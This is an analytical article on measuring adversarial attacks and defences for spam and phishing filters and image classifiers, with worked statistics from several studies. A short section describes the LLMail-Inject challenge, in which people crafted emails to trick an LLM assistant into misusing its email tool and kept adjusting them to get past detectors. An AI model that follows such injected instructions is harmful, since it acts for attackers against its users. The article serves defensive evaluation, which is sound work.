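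They tested the filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam, the results were:

| Attack | Missed by the undefended filter | Missed by the defended filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 (19.5%) | not reported |
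| Adding words | 481 (100%) | 93 (19.3%) |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 (84.8%) | 164 (34.1%) |

The undefended filter, naive Bayes, blocked two of the 2,412 legitimate messages. The defended filter blocked none in the word-addition test and one in the synonym test, so it did not succeed by blocking more legitimate mail.

Both filters were tested on the same 481 messages, and the totals alone are enough to put an upper limit on the margin of error. In the word-addition test, every message passed the undefended filter, so the defence could not let any new ones through, and it stopped 388. The difference is 81 percentage points, with a margin of about 4. In the synonym test, the difference is 51 points. The totals do not show how many messages passed both filters, but even in the worst case the margin would be under 7 points.

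These figures overstate how much the defence would help, because the spammer in the tests assumed that the filter was undefended. A spammer who knew about the defence could exploit it by sending some messages undisguised. The defended filter is built on the assumption that spammers disguise every message worth disguising, so it assigns the undisguised version of such a message zero probability of being spam and lets it through. In the word-addition test, all 387 messages that naive Bayes had caught were worth disguising. Under the filter's rule, all 387 would have passed if the spammer had sent them unaltered, for a success rate of at least 80%, which is why the missing entry in the table matters.

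Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides adapt over several rounds. The spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the defended filter's verdicts and attacked that model. The defended filter did better than naive Bayes in every round, but when the spammer could add words, its performance alternated between two levels. Words the spammer used heavily in one round became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again. A test of a single round could have measured either level.

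The false positive rates were also less closely matched than they look. When Dalvi and colleagues made blocking a legitimate message 1,000 times as bad as missing spam, the defended filter missed 229 messages (48%) in the synonym test instead of 164, but the number of legitimate messages it blocked fell only from one to zero. A sample of 2,412 legitimate messages is too small to tell whether two filters this precise run at the same operating point.

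### What happens if the spammer holds back the hopeless messages

In the synonym test, 73 messages did not pass the undefended filter because no disguise was worth its cost, so the spammer sent them unaltered. This cost nothing in the test, but with even a tiny cost of sending, a rational spammer would have held all 73 back:

| | Undefended filter | Defended filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Spammer sends all 481** | | |
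| Attempt rate | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate per attempt | 85% | 34% |
| Success rate per opportunity | 85% | 34% |
| **Spammer holds back the 73** | | |
| Attempt rate | 85% | 85% |
| Success rate per attempt | 100% | 40% |
| Success rate per opportunity | 85% | 34% |

If the spammer holds back the 73 messages, the success rate per attempt against the undefended filter rises from 85% to 100%, although the same 408 messages get through. The defended filter also blocks those 73, because the spammer has no practical disguise for them and would have to send them unaltered. Holding them back therefore raises the success rate per attempt against the defended filter from 34% to 40% (164 out of 408).

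A tester has to assume the same policy for both filters. Comparing a selective spammer's 100% against the undefended filter with an unselective spammer's 34% against the defended one would make the defence look better than it is. The attempt rates are equal here only because the spammer chose messages in both cases by predicting the undefended filter's verdicts, and a spammer who understood the defence would choose differently.

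### When the filter is unsure about the attacker

Dalvi and colleagues' filter requires exact values for a spammer's gains and costs. In the later *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro and colleagues replaced these values with a range of guesses. Their filter simulates many possible spammers with different gains, costs and attitudes to risk, and finds the best disguise for each. If 30% of the simulated spammers would turn one message into another, the filter gives that change a probability of 30%.

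They tested it on Spambase, with a spammer who could add at most one word to each email. The spammer could also decide "not to attack", but this meant sending the spam unaltered, so it was still an attempt. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues give these averages over 100 random divisions of the data in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*:

| | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
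|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 88.6% | 19% | about 7% |
| Naive Bayes, attacked spam | 76.1% | 50% | about 7% |
| Defended filter, attacked spam | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(The paper prints the false positive rate for naive Bayes as 0.680, which must be a misprint, since the accuracy figures imply a rate of about 0.07.)

The false positive rates differ, which here puts the defended filter at a disadvantage. It missed less spam even though it blocked less legitimate mail, so raising its false positive rate to 7% would probably have widened the gap in missed spam.

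The share of attacked spam that naive Bayes missed had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the 100 divisions, compared with 2.2 for the defended filter. On a single division, naive Bayes could easily have missed 25% or 75%. The best way to handle this variation is to calculate the difference between the filters within each division and report how much that difference varies. The divisions share most of their emails, so treating them as 100 independent experiments would give too narrow a confidence interval.

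Naveiro and colleagues ran both filters on the same set of altered emails, so at most one of the filters faced an attack designed for it. They also tested the defended filter against spammers whose beliefs about it differed from those it was built to expect. Its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout, and when the spammer's beliefs were far from the expected ones, it did better than a version that allowed for no uncertainty about them. When the assumptions were nearly right, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter less accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure of attack success, because about 39% of the emails were spam and a filter with 87% accuracy could be missing a third of it.

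The filter also has a milder form of the weakness in Dalvi and colleagues' design. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the filter blocks less legitimate mail because it assigns a very low probability to a spammer sending spam unaltered. The same assumption would benefit a spammer who did send unaltered spam.

### When a defence is worth its false alarms

The defended spam filters blocked no more legitimate mail than the undefended ones. Defences for image classifiers usually have a clearer cost. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* cites a model for recognising small photographs whose accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 87.3% after it was trained to resist attacks. To weigh this loss against the gain on attacked images, the paper defines a correct classification rate:

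correct classification rate = (1 − ρ) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + ρ × accuracy on attacked inputs

When there are no attacks, the undefended model is 7.9 percentage points more accurate than the defended one. Its lead shrinks as ρ, the share of all inputs that an attacker has altered, rises. The two models are equally accurate when ρ is about 17%, which implies that the defence adds about 39 percentage points of accuracy on attacked images. The paper recommends the undefended model when ρ is below 17%.

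The best defence can also depend on ρ. Among four versions of another defence for the same kind of photographs, one was best when attackers altered between about 10% and 30% of inputs, and another was best above 30%. The other two were never the best. Below 10%, the undefended model again did better than all four.

The 17% figure assumes that every mistake costs the same, which is seldom true of a spam filter. For a filter, the equivalent rule is that the defence pays if:

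malicious share × drop in attack success rate > harmless share × rise in false positive rate × relative cost of a false positive

The relative cost is the number of missed attacks that would do as much harm as one false positive. Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate by 30 percentage points and raises the false positive rate by half a point:

| Relative cost of a false positive | Malicious share above which the defence pays |
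|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 63% |

Both formulas use the same share of attacks for both filters, so they leave out deterrence. An owner who measures ρ while the defence is deterring attackers will undervalue the defence. The owner should compare the number of undetected attacks with and without the defence, given the same opportunities to attack. In the earlier example, the defence prevented 530 undetected attacks. If it also caused 100 extra false positives, it would be worthwhile as long as a false positive did less harm than 5.3 undetected attacks.

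### Recent tests with attackers who adapt

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people wrote emails to trick a language-model assistant into sending an email for them. Participants could keep adjusting their attacks to try to beat each defence. An attack succeeded only if the assistant made the right request to its email tool and the defence did not detect it. Detectors blocked many submissions that would otherwise have worked.

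The challenge compares defences by the share of submissions that succeeded. Participants decided how often to try, which can distort the comparison. If beginners give up on a difficult defence and experts keep going, the success rate against it will reflect the experts. If one expert sends 5,000 failed versions before finding one that works, the rate will be tiny even though the defence has been beaten. The share of participants who eventually succeed, out of all who tried, would be a useful second figure.

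Some recent tests still do not use an adaptive attack. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* includes a "post-attack accuracy", the filter's accuracy on altered emails after software has cleaned up their text. This measures how well the cleaning undoes existing alterations. A phisher who knew about the cleaning could run the same kind of software and keep only the alterations that survived it.

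### Gmail's new text reader

Google's RETVec is one of the few defences with published results from a large working spam filter. Spammers often misspell words or swap letters for similar-looking symbols so that a filter does not recognise the words. RETVec turns each word into a list of 256 numbers, and its designers trained it to give a word and its misspellings similar numbers.

In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first compared their method with others on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. They ran three attacks that alter individual characters, on the same 1,000 articles for each method. The average attack success rate was 71.3% with SentencePiece, a widely used way to split text into pieces, and 44.8% with RETVec. These rates exclude articles the classifier had already mislabelled. Over all 1,000 articles, the share mislabelled under attack was 74.2% with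 SentencePiece and 48.3% with RETVec, so the choice of denominator makes little difference here.

The 44.8% is an average over three general-purpose attacks. Bursztein and colleagues found that RETVec performed worst on deleted letters, so an attacker who knew this might do better by concentrating on deletions.

They then trained a version of a model from Google's spam filter with RETVec in place of SentencePiece and changed nothing else. At the same false positive rate of 0.80%, the new version's detection rate was about 0.51 percentage points higher, and it caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed. These figures imply that the old version missed about 1.34% of spam and the new one about 0.83%.

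Google (2023) described the result differently when it announced that Gmail was using RETVec, saying the change had improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%. A filter that already catches almost 99% of spam cannot catch 38% more, so the 38% presumably means the same reduction in missed spam. The fall in false positives must come from a different comparison, because the paper's comparison held the false positive rate fixed.

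Neither figure is an attack success rate against RETVec. The paper's test used Google's own collection of emails, and any disguises in it were probably meant for earlier filters. The improvement is real for that mail, but it does not show how much spam would get through once spammers adjusted their disguises to RETVec.

### What live logs leave out

A filter's logs reveal neither the attacks it missed nor the ones that attackers held back, so a fall in flagged attacks is hard to interpret. Suppose a filter flags 900 attacks a week, and after the owner adds a defence it flags 600. Very different events could explain the fall:

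| | Attacks launched | Flagged | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| After: the defence works, and attackers hold back | 620 | 600 | 20 |
| After: attackers have found a weakness in the defence | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| After: the defence does nothing, but attackers are busy elsewhere | 667 | 600 | 67 |

User complaints reveal some missed attacks, but mainly the ones people recognise. Staff could also check a random sample of the mail that passed. If one in 10,000 passed messages is malicious, checking 30,000 will find about three attacks, too few to compare two filters.

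A cheaper method is to run both filters on the same incoming mail, let one of them decide what to block, and have staff check only the messages on which the two disagree. Suppose the filters disagree on 2,000 out of a million messages:

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the defended filter | 900 | 300 |
| Flagged only by the undefended filter | 500 | 300 |

The defended filter caught 400 more attacks than the undefended one, and both blocked the same number of legitimate messages. The staff can find this out without knowing how many attacks both filters missed, because messages with the same outcome under both filters don't affect the difference between them. But they can't calculate either filter's attack success rate without that number.

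This method is also limited because attackers get feedback only from the filter that blocks their messages, so they adapt to that one. If the undefended filter makes the decisions, the defended filter is tested on disguises meant to evade the undefended one, and it cannot deter attackers, who never encounter it.

The owner could instead assign each account at random to the defended or the undefended filter, so that both filters make real decisions. If attackers can't tell which accounts have the defence, they will respond to the average of the two filters, and the test will understate how much the defence would deter them if every account had it. If they can tell, some will move from the defended accounts to the undefended ones. This exaggerates the benefit, because the system would have no undefended accounts to move to if every account had the defence.

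The owner can measure detection directly by sending harmless copies of known attacks through the live filter, because the number sent is known. This gives the success rate for attacks the owner thought of, but not the number of opportunities real attackers have. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* treats the share of inputs an attacker can influence as a fixed number, but notes in a footnote that in practice neither side knows it. Without that share, an owner cannot calculate a success rate per opportunity from logs, and needs a controlled test in which the tester chooses the opportunities.
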